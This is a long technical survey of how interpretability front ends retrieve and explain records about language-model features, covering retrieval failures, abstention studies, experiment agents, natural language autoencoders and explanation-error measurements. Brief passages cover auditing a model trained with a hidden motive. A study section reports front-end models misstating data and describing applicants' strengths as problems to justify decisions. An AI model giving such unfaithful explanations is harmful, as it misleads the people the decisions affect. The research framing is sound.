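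The remedy is to filter records by version before searching them by meaning. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested this approach on 869 questions about software versions. One language model answered 40.5% correctly with plain similarity search and 85.5% with a system that first identified the document and version. The study also found that questions about what changed between versions needed separate treatment, because the answer often appears in neither document. If a user asks whether version 1 also had a feature for weekdays, retrieving more records is not enough, and a program has to compare the two sets of features.

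A search can return the wrong feature when two features have similar labels. Suppose a user asks which feature responds to weekdays. The question's wording is closest to the label of feature 880 in layer 9, so the search may put that record first and leave out feature 4071. Similar labels are common in real data. In ELIA's analysis of "The capital of France is", features labeled "country-related phrases" appear in layers 8, 19 and 20, and features labeled "country-related terms" appear in layers 10 and 31.

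Labels can also be more alike than the features they describe. Li and colleagues describe two features of Gemma-2-2b that both respond to superhero names. One seems to represent heroes in general, while the other also responds to Harry Potter but not to mythical heroes such as Hercules. A search for "hero" cannot separate them by label alone. The system should list several candidates with their layers, numbers and a few example texts instead of silently choosing the top result.

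Suppose feature 4071 is relabeled "scheduled times" after more tests, but the old record stays in the store. If a user asks whether the feature detects days of the week, the question will match the old label better than the new one. Bacellar (2026) studied this problem with security warnings in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*. A warning that a flaw has no fix closely matches the question "Is this still unpatched?", but the later notice of a fix uses different words, and in one example it ranked 420th.

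Bacellar's solution was to find any relevant document, take the software's identifier from it, and then look up everything else with that identifier. This raised the score from 0.270 to 0.975 on a measure that penalises retrieving outdated documents without their replacements. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported that no fix existed on 39% of the questions when it answered from similarity search results, and on 16% when it answered from the two-step search. A feature store can apply the same method by fetching every record for layer 12, feature 4071, and putting the most recent label first.

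### When nothing is found

Exact lookup sometimes returns nothing, and the reason matters to the user. If someone asks about feature 20,500 and the autoencoder has only 16,384 features, the feature does not exist. If the feature exists but nobody has analysed it, the store has no record. If the record exists but contains no removal test for "deadline", only that part of the question has no answer. A program can distinguish these cases without help from the front-end model. In the last case, it can name the missing test and mention the one that the record does contain.

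When no stored record answers a question, the worst response is to pass the front-end model the nearest record from a similarity search. The search nearly always returns something, because some record is always the closest, and models are much better at noticing that evidence is missing than that it is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on general-knowledge questions and told them to decline if the passages were insufficient. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time. Setiawan then replaced the correct name in a relevant passage with a wrong one, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn. The models now answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong name.

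Setiawan also had the models answer from memory and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut the rate to 13.3% but threw out many correct answers. The method would hardly help with feature 4071, because a language model has no memory of what a numbered feature does. But a wrongly retrieved record, unlike Setiawan's altered passages, still carries its own layer and feature number. A program can compare those numbers with the request and reject any record that doesn't match.

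Searching again is also risky. In *Beyond Top-K*, an agent that could query a similarity index repeatedly nearly always found something but gave more unsupported answers than any other system tested. The front end may still offer related records, as long as it presents them as different features and lets the user decide whether to open one.

### Similar training documents

ELIA also has a page element called Influence Tracer, which retrieves documents from Dolma, a training corpus for OLMo models. It embeds the user's prompt, compares it with stored document embeddings, and shows the closest documents. Eidt and Feldhus present these as *potential* sources of the model's response.

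The documents the search returns may have had no effect on OLMo-2's response. The search compares documents with the user's prompt, not with the response, so a page containing the question "What is the capital of France?" could rank above one containing the answer. Even a document that closely resembles the response might be one of thousands that contain the same fact, and the model could have learned the fact without it.

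Influence is stricter than similarity. It means how the output would change if the document had been absent from training. Testing this directly requires retraining the model without the document, which takes far too much compute for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a search that uses the subject model's own internal representations, but claims only similarity, because a claim of influence would require such estimates.

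Similarity and influence can rank documents very differently. In one example from *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), the document that ranked third by similarity ranked 9,772nd by estimated influence. Agreement between the rankings was only 1% with a simple gradient-based estimate of influence, but rose to 11% with a better one. Influence estimates have errors, but the rise suggests that similarity carries some information about influence.

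*OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in the full training data that match parts of an OLMo model's output word for word. A match proves that the wording was in the training data, which ELIA's search can't show. It doesn't prove that the model got the wording from that document.

A front-end model could easily turn ELIA's list into "OLMo-2 learned this from the following pages", especially if the prompt contains the word "influence". A designer can make this less likely by giving the list a plainer name, such as "training documents similar to your prompt".

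### Instructions that narrow the answer

Once the right record is in the prompt, the designer can still limit what the front-end model does with it. A typical set of instructions for the running example might be:

- After each statement, name the record and the field that support it.
- Copy numbers exactly, and mention how many prompts a test covered.
- If a part of the question has no answer in the record, write that for this part and answer the rest.

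The main benefit of citations is that a program can check that the cited record was in the prompt and that the quoted number occurs in the cited field. The model should cite as it writes, since Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that links added afterwards pointed to the right field less than half the time. A correct citation can still accompany an overstatement, such as the claim that feature 4071 makes the model predict "morning".

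The instruction to decline works well for simple gaps. Mohammadi wrote questions with three parts and gave the models reference material that often covered only one or two of them. Without any instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. A short instruction to use only the material and to admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. It caused few needless refusals, with Llama declining to answer 7% of the covered parts and Haiku none. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

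The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. When the material included "many job sites prohibit bots", a model answered "No" without qualification. Another answer changed "Most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". One judge model flagged such errors in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger judge flagged them in 17% and 19%. Records about components contain many qualifiers that a model could drop in the same way, which is why the instructions above require the number of prompts.

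Vague evidence is harder for models to handle than missing evidence. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked which specific disease a drug treats and supplied a passage that named only the broader disease family. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer less often than when the passage named neither the disease nor its family. The difference was 13.8 percentage points after adjusting for question difficulty, and about half of the additional answers were wrong.

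Rayeed and colleagues then told the models to decline multiple-choice questions when the passage named only a broad category. The models declined more often, but even when the passage contained the exact answer, which reduced correct answers by 6.3 points. When they answered from a vague passage, they were right only 48% to 65% of the time. In a smaller test without answer options, no model named the exact disease from a vague passage, and many just repeated the disease family, which is a less harmful mistake.

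Labels are often vague in this way. If a user asks whether feature 4071 responds to "Sunday", the label "days of the week" suggests that it does, even though the feature may cover only some of the days. Telling the front-end model to be careful with broad labels may not be enough. It is better to have a program search the stored example texts for "Sunday" and give the model the result, even if it finds no matches.

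The number of records in the prompt also matters. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered answerable questions and their source texts to introduce flaws such as contradictions and missing facts. They then asked more than 30 models to either answer or decline with the correct reason. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the top score was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1. The questions with several documents were also more complex, which explains some of the drop.

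Strong caution did not solve the problem. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may balance these errors better. Even so, there is little reason to make the task harder by including unneeded records. For a question about feature 4071 alone, the prompt should contain that feature's record and leave out feature 880's, even if their labels are similar.

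## The case for fresh measurement in place of stored records

Templates and free-written answers both depend on the store containing what the user needs, and often it can't, because users tend to ask about texts that nobody has tested. They may ask why the subject model gave a certain answer to their own prompt, or what it would have written without a certain component. The store has only one removal test for feature 4071, so answering a question about a different prompt requires running a new test.

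Storing more results has limited value because components interact. Removing one component may change nothing if another compensates, so a thorough store would have to cover combinations too. An autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features, and the effect of removing a pair can differ from prompt to prompt. Nobody can run all those tests in advance, but a system can run the few relevant ones after a user asks a question.

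One way to take fresh measurements is to let an agent write and run experiments on the subject model. Another is to train a language model to turn the subject model's internal activity directly into words.

### HyVE, an agent that tests its own guesses

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces an agent called HyVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". HyVE starts from a circuit that other methods have already located and works out what each component does. For every component, a language model goes through four steps:

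1. It observes the component. It writes Python code to inspect the component's activity, runs the code and summarises the result, without changing anything in the subject model.
2. It proposes a short, testable hypothesis about the component's role.
3. It tests the hypothesis by intervention, for example by removing the component or replacing its output with the output from another text. Before running the test, it writes down what result it expects. It should treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.
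4. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it proposes a new one that takes the result into account. After three failed rounds, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on.

HyVE then gives each component one of five role tags and infers what task the whole circuit performs.

In one example, the subject model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". HyVE found that a first-layer feed-forward network gave very different outputs for "x" and for other tokens, and hypothesised that the network detects "x". HyVE then swapped the network's outputs between "x" and another token. The subject model's answers changed almost as if the tokens themselves had changed, with 97% of the full effect in one direction and 99% in the other.

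The paper's benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from models trained to follow short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, so the researchers could work out each component's correct role from the program. Famous circuits would be a weaker test, because an agent might remember the published explanation.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
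|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two judge models rated each component's description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower rating counted. The Qwen model dates from 2025 and the others from the first half of 2026. Newer models are much better at programming, so the figures for running code are probably the most out of date.

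The role tags are less impressive than they look because many can be guessed from the component's type. Three of the five tags apply only to feed-forward networks, and the other two only to attention heads. By the benchmark's counts, always picking the most common tag for each type would be right 64% of the time without any experiment.

Task accuracy doesn't reliably show that an agent ran good experiments, because the agent sees five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs and can guess the task from them. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent with no set procedure to follow. Each described the task correctly 77% of the time, but Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the subject model.

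### Why HyVE's tests fail more often than its hypotheses

Human raters scored HyVE's work on 17 components. The hypotheses from the three commercial models nearly always followed from the observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2. The plans for testing those hypotheses scored lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude, although the raters often disagreed about the plans.

A common flaw was testing a weaker claim than the one in the hypothesis. In the circuit that counts "x", HyVE's hypothesis was that an attention head calculates the fraction of "x" tokens by reading earlier positions, and its proposed test was to remove the head and see how the answers changed. That could show that the subject model depends on the head, but not how the head works. For example, one description of this head wrongly added that it attends mostly to "x" tokens. The head actually attends equally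 to all earlier tokens, but removing it could not have revealed this.

GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but almost half of its code stopped with an error, so it left more hypotheses unresolved than the other two commercial models. Across the four models, typical coding mistakes were arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and positions that were off by one.

Testing still improved the results. Without it, the share of correct task descriptions fell for all four models, by 1 to 14 percentage points.

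The researchers also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama 3 8B, using a circuit of ten components involved in adding three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini explained only one fully correctly, although it had scored highest for task descriptions on the small circuits. Its explanations often treated activity that only correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

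This circuit also shows why removing one component at a time can mislead. Claude hypothesised that one attention head carries the third number to the end of the prompt. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude then hypothesised that it might be a backup. Claude removed the head together with two others that do the same job, and accuracy fell further than when only those two were removed. A stored record of only the first test would make the head look unimportant.

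Running the whole benchmark with the commercial models cost $34 to $148, or about $0.21 to $0.91 per component. At those prices, testing all 50 million features in Neuronpedia's search would cost roughly $10 million to $45 million, and experiments on larger subject models would cost more. Spending a dollar to test a particular component when somebody asks about it is far easier to justify.

### Starting from a stored label

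An agent can also use stored records. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe InterpAgent, which can start from an existing label or from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. They consider one-shot labels useful for exploration but easy to overturn with counterexamples.

InterpAgent treats the label as a hypothesis. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs all 24 through the subject model. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures and proposes a revision based on the weakest scores. If quite different hypotheses score equally well, it reports that the feature has several meanings.

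One feature had a label about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. After more tests, InterpAgent found that it mainly responded to informal French, which the label didn't mention. The same method would probably show quickly that the label of feature 4071 is wrong, because the agent would only need to try some texts that mention deadlines and appointments but no days.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised hypothesis ranked above the original label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each label competed against up to four revisions. If a label and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also used the same measures to guide and rank its revisions. Individual cases such as the French feature are therefore better evidence for the method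 than these percentages.

InterpAgent can also find features without labels. It runs groups of prompts through the subject model and looks for features that are much more active on one group than on the rest. A user interested in deadlines could find feature 4071 this way even though its label mentions only days. The search produces many false leads, though. A language model that screened the candidates kept only 0.2% to 4% of them.

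### Training a model to describe internal activity

Agents need many steps to answer one question. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer in a single step. Their explainer model can take a feature's direction, or a list of numbers from inside the subject model, as if it were a word in the prompt. They trained explainers for three tasks:

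- describing what kind of text activates a feature
- predicting how the output changes when a program replaces some of the subject model's activity with activity from another text
- predicting whether the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when a hint is removed

For each question q, an existing method supplied the correct answer E. Training then minimised

L = −E_q[log p(E | q)]

Here E_q means the average over questions, and p(E | q) is the probability that the explainer gives the correct answer. For feature descriptions, the "correct" answers were labels from Neuronpedia, so the explainer learns to imitate stored labels and may learn their mistakes too.

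The explainer's descriptions of features left out of training got a simulation score of 0.45, slightly better than the stored labels at 0.43. When its activity was replaced, Qwen3-8B predicted its own output exactly in 64% of cases, up from 5% before training, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 49%, up from 3%. On questions with hints, Qwen was exactly right 63% of the time, and an instruction-tuned version of Llama only 18%.

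Much of the explainers' success with replaced activity seems to come from reading the prompt. When Li and colleagues trained explainers without access to the activity, accuracy fell only to 60% for Qwen and 45% for Llama. So an explainer can give a correct answer that depends very little on what happens inside the subject model.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 feature descriptions that a judge model had given the lowest score. Only 27% were real failures by the explainer. Most of the others came from bad stored labels, inconsistent judging or features that were rarely active. Because the sample included only the lowest-scoring descriptions, these figures don't measure how often the explainer invents content overall.

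The method's main practical advantage is that it needs few examples. Llama reached 71% of its final score for feature descriptions with under 1% of the training features. Researchers could carefully label a small part of a store and use an explainer to draft the rest.

### Natural language autoencoders

For most internal activity, nobody has a correct description to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by training two models together. The first, the verbalizer, turns a list of numbers h from inside the subject model into a short English text. The second, the reconstructor, has only the text and tries to recover the numbers, giving h′. Training minimises the average error:

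L = E‖h − h′‖²

A reconstruction score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting too far from that starting point.

The autoencoder's texts can provide useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

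In another test, an auditing agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it. The tool clearly helped, but the agent still failed in most of its attempts.

The texts also contain a lot of invented content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model compare the autoencoder's claims with the text Opus 4.6 was reading. About 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. For a short rhyme about a rabbit, the autoencoder quoted a nonexistent line about wearing a white jacket.

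A reader can catch that kind of error by looking at the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, since there is no text to compare them with.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a text describes an internal state accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an internal state while describing it wrongly. Similarly, "the woman in the red coat" may lead you to the right person even if her coat is orange.

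In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the reconstruction from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B depended on specific claims by making them false one at a time. It clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test misses some cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

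### Asking questions about internal activity

A natural language autoencoder writes a general description, but a front end has to answer particular questions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalizers to answer questions. Rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The verbalizers also made confident false statements. For example, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one produced an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. The researchers think that a question gives the model a cue to invent an answer around.

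Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to reconstruct the original text from the subject model's activity without seeing the question. A second model then answers from the reconstructed text alone, which the user can inspect. On short texts processed by Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored an average of 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. A single model both guided the training and graded the answers, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

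A front end could also show how certain an answer is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained models to keep a secret word and asked other models to recover it from their internal activity. For free-text answers, the most reliable confidence estimate came from generating twenty answers and checking how many agreed. This takes about twenty times as much computation per question, and agreement can't rule out an error that all twenty answers share.

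Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Using these rewards throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague. Longer ordinary training made the descriptions less useful for identifying mathematical methods and the period in which a text was written, even as reconstruction kept improving.

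An experiment is probably better than stored records for answering questions about what would happen under different conditions. To find out how a changed prompt would affect a model's behaviour, for example, an agent can run the changed prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which natural language autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the written conversation alone for predicting this effect.

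### Can anyone check a fresh answer?

The main objection to fresh measurement is that the user has no earlier record to check the answer against. The same agent may choose the test, write the code, interpret the result and explain it to the user, so one early mistake can affect every later step. Repeating the work may also give a different answer. In three runs of HyVE on the same 31 circuits, Claude's accuracy on task descriptions had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

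A reasonable reply is that the experiment log can serve as the record. InterpAgent already logs every prompt, measurement and intervention. For feature 4071, a log might look like this:

| Field | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| First hypothesis | Feature 4071 responds only to days of the week |
| Test | 12 texts with day names, 12 with other scheduled times |
| Result | Active on 11 texts with day names and 9 with other times |
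| Decision | Refuted |
| Second hypothesis | Feature 4071 responds to scheduled times |
| Removal test, 50 prompts | Probability of "morning" fell on 31, rose on 8 and barely changed on 11 |
| Failed code runs | 2 |

The front-end model can base its answer on this log, as it would on a stored record, or a program can insert the results into a template. The next user who asks about feature 4071 can see the same log, and a researcher can rerun the code to check the findings.

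The log has to include failures as well as successes. HyVE keeps its last hypothesis even when no test has supported it, and a user who sees only the final description would not know that. An agent that runs ten tests may also find one that supports its hypothesis by chance, so the user needs to know about the other nine.

A log can show that an agent skipped an experiment, as Claude Code often did, but it can't guarantee that the agent chose the right experiment. The plan to remove an attention head from the circuit that counts "x" would look fine in a log, even though removing the head could not test how it worked, so someone still has to check whether the experiment tests the claim.

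The reply is weaker for natural language autoencoders. A system can save the internal activity and the generated text, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a particular statement. The text is better treated as a hypothesis to test. In the rabbit rhyme, the generated text suggested that Opus 4.6 had planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to find the matching change in activity, and applied that change to Opus 4.6. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. A front end that reports this plan should cite the intervention and its success rate as well as the text.

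## Which errors remain when the right record is in the prompt

Suppose the analysis was sound, the program found the right record, and all of it is in the prompt. The front-end model then only has to restate the record, so better retrieval will not fix any mistakes it still makes.

The most detailed measurement comes from explanations of tables rather than neurons. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave five language models complete and correct data about people a prediction model had rejected, and counted the mistakes in the explanations.

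### A test with complete data

The data came from four public datasets: loan applications from 1970s Germany, a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, records of Portuguese secondary-school students, and a study of law students. For each dataset, the researchers trained a model to estimate the risk of a bad outcome, such as failing the bar exam. A risk above a threshold meant an unfavourable decision, such as no loan or compulsory remedial classes. The researchers picked 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each dataset and calculated their SHAP scores.

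For each person, the prompt contained:

- a description of the dataset and of what SHAP scores mean
- the person's value for every input variable, often with the average among people who got a favourable decision
- the predicted risk and the threshold
- the three most important input variables in order, with their SHAP scores

The front-end model had to explain the decision in at most 250 words, including which variables mattered most and whether each had counted for or against the person. The prompt contained all of this information, so neither retrieval nor missing data could have caused a wrong value, direction or order.

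Another language model, from a company that made none of the five, then extracted the stated values, directions and order from each explanation, and the researchers compared these with the data. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The other six had one mistake each, three of them in the values.

| Front-end model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Lowest sign accuracy on any dataset |
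|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 97.7% (students) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 91.7% (students) |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% (loans) |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% (loans) |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% (loans) |

Values were the easiest part, since the model only has to copy them. Even the weakest model got at least 90% of them right on every dataset. Claude made few value errors, and its error rate is close to the extractor's own, so some of them may be the extractor's mistakes.

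The models differed much more in how often they got directions right. On loans, GPT-4o mini did only a little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Each explanation covered three variables, so GPT-4o mini made nearly one direction error per explanation on average, while Claude made about one in every 24 explanations.

The two best models were weakest at ordering the variables. In most rank errors, the model named the right three variables but in the wrong order, so at least two were misplaced. At Claude's rank accuracy of 92.4%, up to about one in nine explanations therefore had the wrong order.

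The most expensive models did best, but all five are behind the best available in late 2026. GPT-4o mini, for example, dates from July 2024. Newer models would probably score higher, but developers often choose small models to save money or to run them on their own computers.

### Plausible falsehoods

In 86% of the direction errors, the explanation made the plausible but false claim that a variable that had helped the person was a reason for the refusal. The two smallest models made this error for 51% to 59% of the helpful variables, compared with 3% for Claude.

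The errors were concentrated on entries that look wrong to a reader. In the loan data, having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history in the category "critical" lowered the predicted risk, although all three sound bad. These three values accounted for 43% of the direction errors on loans. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time, clearly below their overall scores.

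A high average accuracy can therefore hide a much higher error rate on surprising entries. That is a serious weakness in an explanation, because a reader could have guessed the unsurprising entries without help.

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the explanations behind the largest differences and found two mechanisms.

**The language model's expectations override the data.** In the prediction model for the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases because, it said, longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The prediction model had learned a different pattern from this dataset, though GPT-4o mini's claim may be true of employees in general. GPT-4o mini also tended to name the checking account as the most important variable in loan decisions, whatever its rank.

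**The model misrepresents facts to justify the outcome.** For a third of the students, all three of the most important variables pointed towards passing. The threshold for remedial classes was a predicted risk of only 10%, so a student could do well on all three and still exceed it. The prompt contained both the risk and the threshold, so the models could have explained this correctly. Instead, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B described strengths as problems. The explanations for some students who had never failed a class included the words "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

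GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the data. It told employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and suggested this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their value for outside offers with the most common one among employees who got a favourable decision.

These errors were more common for women than for men. More than half of the women in the employee data had one to five years of experience, while about a quarter of the men did. GPT-4o mini therefore got the direction of the most important variable right for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. Changing the stated age of young employees made almost no difference to these errors, which suggests that the models responded to the experience value rather than the group.

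The explanations also included irrelevant data from the prompt. In the prompt for students, the researchers stated that the prediction model had not used health. When they changed a student's health from good to bad, the share of GPT-4o mini's explanations that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. In nearly half of its mentions of poor health, GPT-4o mini claimed that health had affected the outcome.

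### What carries over to components

Nobody appears to have repeated this measurement on records about neurons, features or circuits, so the percentages should not be applied to them, though the mechanisms are more likely to apply.

Copying values should also be easy when the right record is in the prompt, although some records contain numbers that are easy to confuse. For example, feature 4071 has a label score of 0.81 and is active on 0.8% of tokens.

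The direction of an effect may be harder to get right with removal tests than with SHAP. In this experiment, a positive SHAP score meant that the variable had raised the risk. With a removal test, the front-end model has to reverse the direction of the observed change. The probability of "morning" fell when feature 4071 was absent, so the feature normally raises it. A model could easily get this backwards, which is another reason to let a program supply the direction.

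Language models have strong priors about loans and jobs. They have none about a feature's number, but the feature's label can create one. The Gemma-2-27B feature labeled "days of the week" actually suppresses day names, which is surprising in the same way as a "critical" credit history that helps an applicant. A weak front-end model might well write that the feature promotes those names.

Questions that begin with "why" make the second mechanism more likely. "Why did the model predict 'morning'?" implies that the retrieved records explain the prediction. If they cover only components that made "morning" less likely, the correct answer is that the records don't contain the cause. A program can detect this case by checking the signs of the recorded effects, then add a sentence to the prompt saying that the cause is not in the records.

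A circuit may also have dozens of components, whereas these explanations covered only three main variables. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence on longer inputs. Nine open-weight models turned short lists of facts into sentences, and a judge model rated how well the sentences matched the facts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.53 with one fact to 4.36 with four to nine facts, though OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the largest models, showed no decline. The models did not have to rank the facts by importance, which was the hardest task for Claude, so ordering many components may cause more trouble than these results suggest.

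### Does the answer come from the record or from memory?

The models in these tests could not have learned anything about the individual applicants in training. But a front-end model asked about a famous circuit could repeat the published explanation without using the record. Such a model would do well in a test on that circuit but fail on a component that nobody has written about.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) came across this problem when they tested whether language models could reproduce published research. They used six circuits whose components human researchers had already explained. The circuits had between 8 and 64 attention heads.

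They compared two systems, both based on Claude Opus 4.1. The first was an agent that designed its own experiments on each component. It could see where an attention head attends and which output tokens a component makes more likely, and it could replace a component's activity with activity from another prompt. It used these tools about 14 times per component, over four or five rounds.

The second system received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description from them in a single pass, much as a front-end model writes an answer from a stored record. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published explanations for that circuit.

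The two systems scored about the same, and neither matched the published explanations consistently. One possible reason is that the fixed results already contained what was needed. Another is that the score covers only the final description, so it doesn't measure the agent's frequent tests of whether a pattern held on new kinds of prompts. The published explanations may also be wrong in places. The most worrying possibility is that both systems had already learned some of the answers.

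#### Reciting a known circuit

To check for this, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the much-studied circuit that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Claude had no web access and ran no experiments. It correctly gave the layer and number of all three heads that copy the right name to the output and all four that suppress the repeated name. It also listed the three heads that detect the repetition, but wrongly included two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

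Claude could recite the answers when asked, but its behaviour during the experiment had not made this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the circuit, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms. An exception was the single-pass system's description of head 9 in layer 9, which used the original researchers' term "name mover". The descriptions also contained mistakes, so an imperfect score does not prove that a model worked from the data.

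A model can also guess well without remembering anything. In another of the six tasks, the subject model reads which object is in which box and then completes "Box Z contains the". Claude said it did not know this circuit, but from a single example of the task it produced a rough account of the steps that resembled the published one. The general function of a component is often easy to guess from the task, so a test should cover details that are hard to guess, such as a probability or the direction of an effect.

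#### Mixing the results with shuffled data

Haklay and colleagues then made the experimental results gradually less informative. For each result, they shuffled the numbers at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The researchers ran both systems on the circuit for "Mary" and "John" at seven values of α. The systems got the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled results at α = 1. Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply.

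The flat part of this curve could mean that the systems were partly relying on memory, so damage to the data made little difference, or that they were using the data and enough of the pattern survived the noise.

A rough calculation shows that the second reading is quite possible. In one of the experiment's prompts, an attention head put 0.87 of its attention on the name of the person receiving a gift. At α = 0.7, the name would keep about 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26. Shuffling would usually move the original peak to another word, which would get about 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61, so the wrong word would get the most attention in that prompt. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the wrong word will keep changing while the recipient's name gets at least 0.26 every time, so someone who compared ten prompts could still find the pattern. At α = 0.9, the name would keep only about 0.09, and at α =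 1 it would keep nothing except by chance.

The flat part is therefore weak evidence of memory, since a system with no memory of the circuit could also produce it. The fall above 0.7 is more informative because it suggests that the systems were not simply reciting the published roles, which they could have kept doing with fully shuffled data.

Memory may still have played a part. Shuffled results still contain data, which seem to show a component doing something else. A model might follow data that contradicts its memory but fall back on memory when there is no data. Running the test with blank results would check for this. Repeating the noise test on an unpublished circuit would help to separate the two readings, because a similar flat part there could not come from memorised findings. The small purpose-built circuits in HyVE's benchmark would be suitable.

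### When supplied text conflicts with what a model knows

Recent studies of general knowledge suggest that larger models mostly follow the text in the prompt, even when it is false. Kochelka and colleagues took facts about Czech and Slovak history and culture, made false versions by swapping in other names, places and dates, and asked models to turn the facts into sentences. On the scale from 1 to 5, sentences based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on average than those based on true ones, and 0.02 points lower for the largest models. With a less reliable judge model, the average difference was 0.18, so part of a measured effect can come from the judge.

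Sometimes a model's memory overrode the facts in the prompt. One list gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, but Llama 4 Scout output 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because that was before Kryl's birth. Adding an instruction to treat all the facts as authoritative barely changed the average score.

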